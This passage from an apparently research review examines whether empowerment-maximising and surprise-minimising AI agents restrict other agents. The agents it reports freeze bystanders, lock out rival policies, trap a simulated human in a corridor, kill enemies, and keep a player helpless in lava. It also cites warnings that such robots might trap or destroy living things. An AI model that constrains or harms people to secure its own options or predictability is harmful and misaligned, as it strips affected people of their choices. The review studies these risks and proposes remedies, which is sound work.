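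**OneRoomCapture3D** contains a single bouncing box, which the agent can freeze or trap by standing near it. Rhinehart and colleagues measured how often the agent captured the box, how often the box was visible to the agent, and the entropy of the box's position over 150 steps. The IC2 agent tended to approach the box and freeze it. An agent rewarded for the sum of niche creation and information gain tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so that it bounced between the wall and the agent. The researchers suggest that this remaining movement kept earning the agent some information gain. The IC2 agent achieved lower entropy, while the agent with the combined reward captured the box slightly more often.

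The researchers also trained an agent to maximise an estimate of its empowerment. This agent looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did in TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, but did not take control of them. That result is consistent with the hall example, where freezing a neighbour raised the agent's empowerment only because the neighbour interfered with its actions. A particle on the far side of a grid barely affects what the agent's actions can achieve.

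Agents in the same environments stopped the movers under one reward and left them alone under another, which is good evidence that the choice of reward can determine whether an agent restricts what moves around it. These comparisons don't show that noise caused the agents to restrict the movers, because Rhinehart and colleagues did not train agents in calmer and noisier versions of each environment. The drive for predictability was also built into the reward, so the experiments don't test whether an ordinary reinforcement learner would develop such a drive.

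These experiments were also weak tests of whether agents will restrict other agents. Tagging a particle took one step and had no other penalty. The particles and the box made no choices that an agent could take away. The monsters were more like agents, but they didn't learn, and they approached as attackers, which makes it harder to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of threat.

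Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies in the large version of their game, but only for an agent that switches between minimising and maximising surprise, depending on which takes it further from the results of random play. This agent avoided the butterflies when there were many and caught nearly all of them when there were very few. With many butterflies, even a random agent caught a large number, so the switching agent could differ more from random play by maximising surprise. Its behaviour changed because its objective changed, so we can't infer from this how the number of movers affects the motive of an agent that always minimises surprise.

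### When the moving things are other agents

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with niche-based rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to "trap or disable" the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They add that a robot deployed among living things without safeguards might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty.

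Whether an agent benefits from trapping another depends on how the other responds. Unlike a box, another agent might cooperate by keeping to a routine if it also gained from being predictable, and then neither would need to restrain the other. It could also resist or retaliate, in which case trying to trap it would create new surprises.

A door-locking experiment partly supports the warning. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained two policies that take turns controlling one body, which moves through rooms that are either dark or full of flashing lights. The Control policy earns reward for familiar observations, as in SMiRL, while the Explore policy earns reward for surprising Control. Control first learned to go to a dark room. After Explore learned to take the body back to the lights, Control learned to lock a door, which made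 it harder for Explore to return there.

Locking the door constrains Explore by reducing the number of states it can reach on its next turn. Control's progression also suggests that a surprise-minimiser may start restricting another agent when hiding stops working. But Explore's reward was the exact opposite of Control's, so Control was responding to an opponent trained to disturb it. A neighbour that is merely hard to predict might not provoke the same response. The two policies also shared a body, so Control could not freeze Explore without immobilising itself.

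Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, simulated 100 robots on a grid, a setup closer to the situation in the warning. Each robot has one neural network that chooses its actions and another that predicts its sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm selects networks by how accurate the predictions are across the whole swarm. A robot can turn or move forward, but it can't enter an occupied square. Some swarms settled into pairs of robots that faced each other and both tried to move forward, so each held the other in place. Others formed longer lines that worked the same way. This is a mild form of constraint, since either robot could have turned away.

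Kaiser and Hamann also varied the noise by flipping each sensor reading with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10% or 15%, and repeated the evolution 20 times at each level. On a sparsely populated grid of 20 by 20 squares, pairs and lines made up 50% of the outcomes without noise, 15% with 5% noise, and none at the two higher levels. Over the same range, random dispersion rose from 40% to 100%. On a more crowded grid of 15 by 15 squares, lines fell from 15% to 0%, while patterns in which the robots packed together rose from 80% to 95%.

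A line depends on exact positions, so one false reading can make a robot turn and break it. Dispersed robots seldom sense each other, and a robot inside a cluster can't leave quickly even if it misreads its surroundings. With noise, the robots therefore spread out where they had room and crowded together where they did not, instead of blocking each other. Crowding also restricts movement, so on the smaller grid the noise may not have reduced constraint at all.

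The swarm experiment is a rare comparison across noise levels, but it varied the noise in the robots' observations rather than randomness in the world. All the robots in a swarm had identical networks and a shared score, so evolution did not favour robots that improved their own predictions at the others' expense. The warning is about robots with separate interests, which might behave differently.

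In more recent work, *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) reward an agent for what it can still learn about how the world works and penalise it for randomness that no amount of learning would remove. As a region becomes familiar, the reward for learning fades and the agent comes to prefer predictable transitions. Under this reward, an agent would have a lasting reason to leave a neighbour or intervene only if the neighbour moved truly at random. Their experiments use the small Butterflies and Maze grids with a single learning agent, so they don't test either response to another learner.

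### Steadying people's energy use

Surprise minimisation has also had a proposed use in which the unpredictable things are people. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated a controller that sets hourly electricity prices for office workers, who respond by shifting their consumption to cheaper hours. They added SMiRL's reward to the controller's usual reward for keeping down the cost of energy:

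total reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward

Here, SMiRL rewards the controller for keeping the workers' energy use over the day familiar. Arnold and colleagues write that this is equivalent to minimising the change in people's energy use from one day to the next, and they regard this stability as good for the workers as well as the controller. With α at about 0.12, the controller settled on a policy in roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, reached the same energy reward, and produced steadier consumption. With α at 0.25 or more, it did worse than a controller with no SMiRL reward.

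The controller did not constrain the workers in the sense used here, because they could still use electricity at any hour if they paid the price it set. It did gain an incentive to keep their habits stable, separate from its incentive to save energy. Arnold and colleagues' controller could only set prices, but one that could also switch off sockets or ration power might keep habits stable by taking options away.

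## An assistant that freezes a bystander

The SMiRL and IC2 agents stopped the things around them because their designers rewarded predictability. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one simulated person on a small grid that also contained a second simulated person. The assistants' reward did not depend on predictability or on the second person, but one kind of assistant still learned to freeze the second person in nearly every layout where it could.

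The experiment grew out of research on assistants that help people without knowing what those people want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, so that the person could reach whatever outcome they turned out to prefer. Compared with assistants that infer a goal, this assistant in some cases avoided failures caused by an ambiguous or wrongly specified goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applied a related objective to a grid with obstacles and to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Both studies paired one assistant with one person, but a robot that helps a nurse in a hospital also affects patients and other staff.

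### The grid, the agents and the two objectives

The grid is five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. It holds a user, whom the assistant is supposed to help, and a bystander. Each earns a point for reaching its own goal, and neither gains when the other fails. They can't move the boxes or walk through each other. Both follow a fixed path-planning rule that finds a short route to the goal and adjusts when the layout changes.

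Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and trained assistants at four levels of capability. At the highest level, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three timesteps. They trained the assistants with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm) for 1.25 million steps, in 50-step episodes.

The experimenters also compared two objectives. The goal-inferring assistant earns reward for making the user likely to reach the user's goal. The experimenters show it that goal, so despite its name it infers nothing, and a wrong guess can't explain its behaviour. The empowerment-maximising assistant earns reward for the user's empowerment and sees neither the user's goal nor the bystander's.

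The layout generator puts the user on a square with few open neighbours and places boxes beside the user, while keeping a route open from the bystander to its goal. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with something to lose. The disempowerment rates apply to layouts of this kind and would probably be lower on grids where nobody starts boxed in.

### Measuring the bystander's loss

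As a formula, Yang and colleagues' measure of the bystander's disempowerment is

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, with a discount on later steps.

The empowerment in this formula is an estimate. For each first move a person could make, the program runs many simulations in which the person makes that move while everyone else moves at random. Everyone, including the person, then moves at random for the remaining steps, and the program records the person's final square. The estimate is the mutual information between the first move and the final square, with every first move equally likely.

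This estimate can be much lower than true empowerment. Suppose a person in a long corridor can step left or right, and the simulation lasts two steps. If they choose both steps, they can reach three squares, so their true empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If they choose only the first step and the second is random, the estimate is 0.5 bits. The assistant's reward is therefore calculated as if the person chooses their first step and then moves at random.

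The measure can also miss constraints. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If a box cut the bystander off from its goal but opened up an equally large area elsewhere, D could be zero.

### What the theorem establishes

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. The bystander ends up disempowered if, in the states the trained assistant visits, the trained assistant takes these actions sufficiently more often than the random assistant would, and its other actions don't make up for the loss.

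Suppose the trained assistant takes five more trade-off actions per episode than the random one would, and each takes 0.2 bits from the bystander. If the rest of its behaviour gives back 0.4 bits, the bystander is 0.6 bits worse off overall.

The theorem links single actions to the total over an episode, which is useful because an action that hurts the bystander now could help it later. But the theorem assumes that the assistant prefers trade-off actions. It doesn't predict which layouts or objectives will produce that preference, or whether noise would strengthen it.

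### Freezing under the two objectives

When the assistants could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring assistant disempowered it in 96% of layouts and the empowerment-maximising assistant did so in 27%. Chance can't account for this 69-point gap, because its standard error would be only about five points even if each figure came from just 100 layouts.

The 96% measures how often the assistant froze the bystander, not how strongly it was inclined to. Freezing uses up the assistant's turn but carries no penalty, so even a tiny benefit to the user can make it worthwhile. Suppose the user needs five moves to reach each new goal. In a 50-step episode, the user can reach ten goals if nobody blocks it, and about 9.8 if the bystander blocks one move in fifty. Once the assistant has cleared the boxes and has nothing better to do, that difference of 0.2 goals is enough to make freezing the bystander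 worthwhile.

The baseline may also cause some freezing to go uncounted. A random assistant presumably uses its freeze action sometimes. If it chose evenly among 20 actions at every step, the bystander would be frozen about 14% of the time. A trained assistant that froze the bystander less often could count as having empowered it. The two objectives can still be compared because both use the same baseline, but either percentage might be higher against an assistant that did nothing.

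### Does modelling the bystander remove the motive?

Yang and colleagues suggest that, for the goal-inferring assistant, the bystander's movement is noise that interferes with getting the user to its goal, and freezing the bystander removes it. They think the empowerment-maximising assistant has less reason to suppress this movement because it already models the bystander as moving at random, so its objective allows for the variability. This is a hypothesis, because they did not vary how random the bystander was.

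Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different kind of objective. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human while an agent tries to reach a goal square. The agent can get there equally quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Some agents received a penalty for side effects. When the penalty compared the current state with the starting state, two of the three ways of measuring the difference led the agent to knock the dish off, because the starting state could not be reached once the human had eaten the dish. When the penalty compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent left the dish alone. The human would have eaten the dish if the agent had done nothing, so preventing the meal would not have lowered the penalty.

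The belt in that restaurant moves one square at a time, so the human's meal is completely predictable. The agent interfered because it was penalized for a change that someone else caused, and uncertainty played no part. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that an added reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward switched off, the agent could earn more of that added reward by departing from a default such as doing nothing. In the restaurant, the incentive comes from an added penalty, and a better baseline removes that incentive. This remedy may not carry over to Disempower-Grid, the test suite of Yang and colleagues, because the goal-inferring assistant has no such penalty and its reason to freeze the bystander comes from the task itself.

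An agent can also have a motive to freeze a neighbour that it models as random. In the hall with two doors, the agent's model included a one-in-five chance that its neighbour would interfere, and freezing the neighbour still raised the agent's empowerment by 0.72 bits. An assistant's motive depends on whether freezing the bystander changes the assistant's score. Freezing can raise the estimate of the user's empowerment if the bystander stays frozen in the simulations that produce the estimate, but it has no direct effect if the simulated bystander moves anyway.

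An earlier result suggests that the motive to freeze can persist. The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) used four hand-designed grids. In one, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for four timesteps. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment froze the bystander more and more as training went on, and the user's empowerment and the bystander's loss rose too. So this kind of objective can make freezing worthwhile in some layouts, which fits the 27% better than a complete absence of motive would.

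The lower rate may have another explanation, suggested by the hall calculation, in which wind reduced the gain from freezing the neighbour. The empowerment estimate includes similar noise because it treats the user as moving at random after its first move. When the user's own path is already that random, removing the bystander's randomness may add little to the estimate. If so, the assistant's model of the user weakens its motive to freeze the bystander, and its model of the bystander may hardly matter.

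The goal-inferring assistant might also freeze the bystander because the bystander gets in the user's way. The user can't walk through the bystander, so even a perfectly predictable bystander could be worth stopping before it entered a narrow passage.

### An ablation that would test the explanation

An ablation is an experiment that changes one component of a system to find out what that component contributes. Here, the experimenters would have to change the bystander's unpredictability while keeping constant how often the bystander stands in the user's way.

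One way to do this is to have the bystander walk round the 16 squares at the edge of the grid, which are kept free of boxes and walls. It always moves clockwise in the predictable version, and in the random version it moves in either direction with equal probability at each step. If it starts on a random edge square, it is equally likely to be on any of the 16 at every later step in both versions. The uncertainty in its next move is zero in the predictable version and 1 bit in the random one. Making it go clockwise nine times in ten would give an intermediate level of 0.47 bits.

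The experimenters would train a separate assistant at each level of randomness, then test them all with the same bystander and a small penalty for freezing it. If the goal-inferring assistants freeze the bystander because it is unpredictable, those trained with a more random bystander should freeze more often, whereas the rate should change little if they do it because the bystander obstructs the user. Blocking the user for several steps in a row could have a different effect from the same amount of blocking spread out, so the experimenters would also need to check that the user's reward was about the same in each training world.

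Two further changes would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If the assistant freezes to remove unpredictability | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the goal-inferring assistant the bystander's next move | It freezes less | If it freezes to prevent obstruction, it still freezes when the bystander is about to get in the way |
| Let the simulated user choose all its moves in the empowerment estimate, with the bystander still random | Little change, because the estimate still allows for a random bystander | If the user's own randomness was hiding the gain, the assistant freezes more |

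This ablation would still concern social unpredictability. To find out whether environmental noise has the same effect, the experimenters would have to add something like slippery floors that move people off course, without changing the bystander's rule.

### Blocking, bottlenecks and omission

Even without a freeze action, an assistant can also constrain a bystander. In one hand-designed grid from the first version, the assistant could push and pull the boxes next to it. It freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the hallway that the bystander needed. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant never pulled the box back, because its reward didn't depend on the bystander's route.

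Limiting the assistant's abilities didn't solve the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. An assistant with no body, which couldn't stand in anyone's way but could move any box from a distance, also disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. In each of these grids, the bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives that Yang and colleagues tried. The objectives were based on the user's options, and one simply counted the squares the user could reach.

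Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the keys and goals in the push-and-pull grid to make 110 layouts. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. Disempowerment persisted when the user and the bystander had different goals, so it did not require them to compete for the same square. The effect depended on the bottleneck, though, and they acknowledge that it doesn't occur in every layout.

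An assistant with a body can also block a passage by standing in it, or disempower a bystander by failing to help it, as in the layout where the bystander stayed trapped in its corner. None of these requires the bystander to be unpredictable. An assistant that blocks a hallway while helping someone else would also block it for a bystander that never moved, so a count of disempowered bystanders includes cases of both deliberate suppression and indifference. The freeze action is better evidence of suppression because it directly affects only the bystander.

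### Including the bystander in the objective

In the conference abstract *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), Yang and colleagues reported multi-agent versions of empowerment that would let an assistant empower one person without harming another. Their fuller experiments show that this protection has a drawback. They tested joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander.

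The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. (In an appendix to the first version, the split is almost reversed, with a rise in 51 layouts and some disempowerment remaining in 55.) Across all 106 layouts, the bystander earned significantly more reward than with the original assistant, and the user earned significantly less. In the original push-and-pull layout, both still did better than with a random assistant.

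Whether the user's loss counts against the remedy depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what actions are available to every bystander, which becomes less realistic as their number grows. These tests used an assistant that could push and pull boxes but couldn't freeze anyone, so they don't show how well the remedy would restrain the goal-inferring assistant when it can freeze the bystander. It disempowered the bystander far more often when it had that ability.

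The idea of joint empowerment comes from van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. They measured how much all the agents' actions together could influence the next state, in tasks where the agents shared one reward. This treats the group almost as a single agent, so one member's loss of influence matters only if it reduces what the whole group can do. Yang and colleagues instead add up two separate values, which gives the bystander its own score.

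A sum still allows one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit and the assistant could raise the user to 3 bits by freezing the bystander, the total would rise from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different way to combine people's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with the least power. The measure of power counts the goals a person can attain, giving more weight to those they can attain reliably. For someone who can choose with certainty among k outcomes, it equals log₂ k, the same as empowerment.

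With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If the assistant freezes the bystander and raises the user to 3 bits, P falls to −0.17. No gain for the user could make up for taking the bystander's last bit. But P can still rise when the bystander loses only some of their bits. If the user starts with 0 bits and the bystander with 2, freeing the user to have 2 bits while the bystander falls to 1 raises P from −0.32 to 0.42.

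Heitzig and Potham also make the assistant averse to uncertainty about how much power people will have in the future. Their objective gives the most weight to outcomes in which people have little power, so the assistant could not satisfy this aversion by freezing people to make them predictable. They leave experiments to later work.

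## Empowerment-maximising agents that share a world

The assistants that froze a bystander acted on someone else's behalf. When each agent instead acts to raise its own empowerment, the effect on the others depends heavily on the world they share. Salge and colleagues, outlining work by Philippe Capdepuy, compare some settings to zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. In others, selfish agents all end up with high empowerment.

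An agent can raise its neighbours' empowerment without trying to. *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013) describes an agent that rearranges its surroundings to give itself more options. A similar agent that took its place would have those extra options too, so a group of selfish agents might build something that benefits them all, as insects build a hive.

According to Belikov, other agents can lower an agent's empowerment by disturbing the results of its actions or by competing with it for the places where it has most control. Only disturbance involves unpredictability, since competition can occur in a completely predictable world. Agents with regular or submissive habits cause little disturbance.

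### Three agents and one food supply

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three agents that eat from one pool of food. The pool holds at most 12 units and grows by a fixed amount at each agent's turn. On its turn, an agent either eats two units or idles. A satisfied agent that doesn't eat becomes "in need", and it dies if it doesn't eat on its next turn either.

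Guckelsberger and Polani measured scarcity as the share of food demand that the pool could not meet if three agents ate constantly for eight rounds. At a scarcity of 0, the pool grows by two units per turn, which replaces what the agents eat. At 0.25, it starts full and grows by one unit per turn. At 0.75, it starts full and doesn't grow.

An agent sees the result of its action only after its two peers have taken their turns, so it has to predict what they will do. It first works out how its action would change its own condition and the pool if it were alone. It then corrects the result using a table of probabilities that covers its peers' eating and the pool's growth. The agent repeats these two steps over the next h rounds for every possible sequence of its own actions, which gives the probability of each final state given each sequence. These probabilities define a channel from action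 sequences to final states, and the capacity of that channel is the agent's empowerment. The agent chooses the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment.

The agents started with one of two beliefs about their peers. Under the greedy belief, the peers eat on every turn. Under the parsimonious belief, they eat with a probability of one half, which approximates agents that eat only every second round. When a prediction was wrong, the agent shifted the relevant probabilities by 0.1, so its initial belief changed slowly.

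### How beliefs about the others changed behaviour

In the first experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani calculated empowerment for every combination of the agent's condition and the pool's level. They did this for both beliefs, for the three levels of scarcity above and for values of h from 1 to 10.

When food was plentiful, an agent that expected greedy peers and looked more than one round ahead ate constantly. If it idled, the pool would rise towards its limit, where different plans end in the same full pool and the agent has fewer distinct outcomes. Guckelsberger and Polani call constant eating risk-seeking, because an agent that keeps the pool low may go hungry if its peers eat more than it expected.

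At a scarcity of 0.25, the same belief had the opposite effect, and expecting others to be greedy made the agent more restrained. Two greedy peers eat four units per round while the pool gains only three, so the pool shrinks even if the agent never eats. A fuller pool now leaves more outcomes within reach, so the agent tried to keep the level high.

At the same scarcity, the parsimonious belief produced a mixed strategy in which the agent ate when the pool was well stocked and saved when the pool fell below a threshold. Agents that looked further ahead started saving at higher pool levels.

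At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent that expected greedy peers often predicted that every plan would end in death. Its empowerment was then 0 whatever it did, so it had no basis for choosing eating over starving. For an agent with the parsimonious belief, the options still differed somewhat in empowerment, and it began saving at once if it looked more than three rounds ahead.

The table shows the highest empowerment that an agent could have in any state, in bits.

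| Scarcity | Greedy belief, 4 rounds ahead | Greedy belief, 6 rounds ahead | Parsimonious belief, 4 rounds ahead | Parsimonious belief, 6 rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 1.95 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 2.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.64 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of unpredictable peers. Compared with the greedy belief, the parsimonious belief makes the peers random but also halves the amount they eat on average, so it changes scarcity as well as social unpredictability.

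Believing that exactly one of the two peers eats in each round would separate the effect of the lower average from that of the randomness, because it keeps the first and removes the second. Take a satisfied agent that looks two rounds ahead, with seven units in the pool and growth of one unit per turn. It has four plans, since it can eat or idle in each round. If both peers always eat, the plans lead to four different outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Its empowerment is also 2 bits if exactly one peer eats in each round, but falls to 1.64 bits if each peer tosses a coin to decide whether to eat. At this level of food, the whole loss therefore comes from uncertainty about the peers. Eating twice and idling before eating both leave the agent satisfied and differ only by two units in the pool, a difference that the peers' random eating can hide.

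In the scarcest world in the table, empowerment is instead higher under the random belief. How much the peers eat matters more there, because two greedy peers would soon empty a pool that doesn't grow.

The second experiment tested whether the beliefs helped the agents survive. Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations, 50 for each combination of 27 scarcity levels, eight values of h and the two beliefs. After eight rounds, survival was about the same under either belief. After four rounds, far more agents were alive under the parsimonious belief when food was very scarce. At a scarcity of 0.75, all the agents with that belief were alive even when they looked only one round ahead.

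These simulations had no environmental noise. The pool grew by a fixed amount, and an agent's actions always had the same effect in the same state. The coin toss existed only in the agents' beliefs.

The agents could still constrain each other, because food that one ate was no longer available to the others, and a dead agent has no empowerment. Eating was their only way to do this, since they couldn't block a peer's access to the pool. But eating also fed them, so greedy eating is not evidence of an inclination to restrict others. Guckelsberger and Polani note that a peer's death might raise a surviving agent's empowerment, once the survivor had updated its beliefs. Scarcity alone could therefore give an agent a motive to get rid of its peers.

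### Dominance and cooperation in groups

Agents in the food simulation affected each other only through the pool. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* covers agents whose movements affect each other directly. For each agent, the others' movements count as noise that blurs the effect of its own. In one dimension, agent n's empowerment in bits is

Eₙ = ½ log₂(1 + fₙₙ²Pₙ / (σ² + Σ fₙₘ²Pₘ)).

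Here Pₙ is the power of agent n's actions, fₙₙ is how strongly those actions affect what agent n senses, and fₙₘ is how strongly agent m's actions affect what agent n senses. The sum is over all the other agents, and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise.

An agent's best way of using its power depends on how the others use theirs, so the researchers use an algorithm called iterative water-filling. It takes one agent at a time, holds the others' choices fixed, and puts that agent's power into the directions where it has the most effect relative to the noise. It repeats this until no agent can gain by changing its choice alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. An egoistic agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment. An altruistic agent takes the action that most increases the empowerment of one other agent, which the researchers specify.

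Their first system was two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could apply torque to its own hinge, and its empowerment measured its influence over its own angle. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together, but each usually had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated a much weaker one. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one could get upright with less strength than it needed when both were egoistic.

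The weaker pendulum lost options, but it isn't clear why. The stronger agent may have gained by suppressing interference, or it may have dragged its neighbour around as a side effect of balancing itself. The researchers varied the agents' strengths, not the noise. Their model's equations of motion are deterministic, and they included sensor noise to keep empowerment finite.

In the second system, 125 agents moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without further control, the flock converged on a single heading and its members lost most of their influence over their own direction. When each agent steered to maximise only its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

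In a flock of 100, 99 agents acted altruistically to increase the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with each other while the leader moved against them, so the leader gained freedom of direction and the others gave up their own.

### Unrelated goals in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) applies POWER, the measure from the power-seeking theorems, to a maze that two agents share. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The human learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions, and the experimenters then freeze those policies. The AI learns the best response to them under reward functions of its own. The two sets of rewards are statistically independent, so the agents' goals are neither opposed nor aligned.

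Harris and simonsdsuo calculated each agent's expected reward for every pair of positions in the 31-cell maze, then correlated the two agents' values. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They also varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether both could occupy the same cell.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
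|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other and so both benefited from keeping apart. It worsened the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

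Blocking the corridor would clearly constrain the human. Unpredictability can't explain its value, because the human's policy was deterministic and the AI had learned its best response to that policy. But POWER measures how useful a position is on average, not what agents do there, and Harris and simonsdsuo do not count how often the AI blocked the corridor.

The choice of rewards may also have caused some of the conflict. Each pair of positions had its own random reward, so the AI's reward depended on the human's position as well as its own. This gave the AI a direct reason to control where the human stood. An agent rewarded only for its own position would have less reason to confine others, unless they got in its way. Harris and simonsdsuo present their findings as existence proofs from a few examples and call for a more systematic study.

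### Killing enemies to stay alive

Most of these worlds are small enough to calculate empowerment more or less directly. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it in much larger ones by training two policies. The first learns a range of skills, and a classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent used. The more skills the classifier can distinguish from a given starting state, the higher the estimate of empowerment there. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which the agent can do many different things.

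They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and meets zombies and skeletons. They defined empowerment over the character's inventory. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward. Early in training, it also built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night.

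The agent learned to dodge enemies and to kill them. A dead agent can't influence anything, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay alive. Ji and colleagues also describe an agent that earned a point for every step it survived. It learned only survival skills, not the more complex crafting.

Killing an enemy is the most extreme form of constraint, because it removes all the enemy's options. The threat from enemies explains the killing better than noise does. They attack the agent, and because the empowerment estimate covered only the inventory, the agent gained nothing directly by making their movements more predictable. The game varies from episode to episode and the agent sees only part of its surroundings, but Ji and colleagues did not compare calmer and noisier versions. Adding harmless creatures that wander at random would show whether the agent kills things merely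 because it can't predict them.

### Characters built to restrict a player

In all these experiments, any loss to another agent was a by-product of the objective. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made it part of the objective. They designed opponents for a dungeon game that choose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment.

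Transfer empowerment is the character's potential influence on what the player senses, and it keeps the character close enough to interfere. The character looks three steps ahead and assumes the player moves at random.

On a platform surrounded by lava, the character moved up to the player and blocked its way. When the designers let the character push, it pushed the player into the lava and stopped it from climbing back. When they also let the character heal the player, it kept the player alive in the lava with too little health to escape. This raised the character's own empowerment because it could control a living player, but left the player with almost none. When the character's own empowerment had less weight, it let the player die.

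The contrast is useful because an agent that only wanted food or a clear path would have no reason to keep a helpless player alive. The character also competed with the player when the designers put a single recharging tile on the platform, pushing the player off the tile if its own health was low. Guckelsberger and colleagues did not vary environmental noise, though they suggest that designers could add noise to a character's model of the world to make the character overconfident or insecure.

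### Noise as distinct from competition

None of these studies trained or tested agents at different levels of environmental noise. They show that agents can lose options to each other without noise. Agents lost options in a food pool with fixed growth and between pendulums with deterministic motion, and blocking became valuable in a maze with a fully predictable human. The outcome changed with the amount of food, the agents' relative strength, how far ahead they planned, or whether two of them could occupy the same place.

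Random growth in the food pool could reduce what an agent gains by controlling its peers. In the example with seven units, an agent would gain 0.36 bits of empowerment if it could hold its peers, whose eating depends on coin tosses, to a fixed schedule. If the pool's growth varied as much as the peers' eating, and the pool were large enough never to run out or overflow, the agent would gain only about 0.03 bits from the same control, because the random growth would still hide the results of its actions.

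However, a small pool can run out, and irregular growth would make that more likely. A food reserve would then become more valuable, as shelter does in the refuge calculation, and so would keeping others away from it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving agents one action that fixes when a peer eats and another that shuts the peer out of the pool, with both requiring the same effort. As growth becomes more erratic, agents should use the first action less if noise matters only as disturbance, and the second more if noise makes them compete for reserves.

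## Learning agents in social dilemmas with noisy information

In social dilemma experiments that vary how uncertain agents are while they learn, uncertainty can lower cooperation, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the agents are uncertain about and whether they all share the uncertainty. Most of these experiments don't directly test whether unpredictability makes agents more inclined to constrain others, because an agent can help its partner or refuse to help but can't take away its partner's options. The learners are also neither risk-averse nor language models, and either kind of agent might respond to noise differently.

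### A public goods game with an uncertain multiplier

In a public goods game, each player decides whether to put its coins into a shared pot. The pot grows by a multiplication factor f, and all the players then share it equally, including those who put nothing in. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained agents on an extended version, in which f can be low enough to make investing wasteful or high enough to make it profitable for every investor. Player i earns

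uᵢ = (f/n) Σ cⱼaⱼ + cᵢ(1 − aᵢ),

where n is the number of players, cⱼ is the number of coins player j starts with, and aⱼ is 1 if player j invests them and 0 if it keeps them. The first term is the player's share of the pot and the second is what it kept.

With two players and four coins each, a player who invests gives up 4 coins, and that investment returns 2f coins to each player. Investing therefore benefits the pair when f is above 1 but benefits the investor only when f is above 2, so the game is a social dilemma between those values. At f = 1.5, both players earn 6 coins if they both invest and 4 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns 3 and the other player earns 7.

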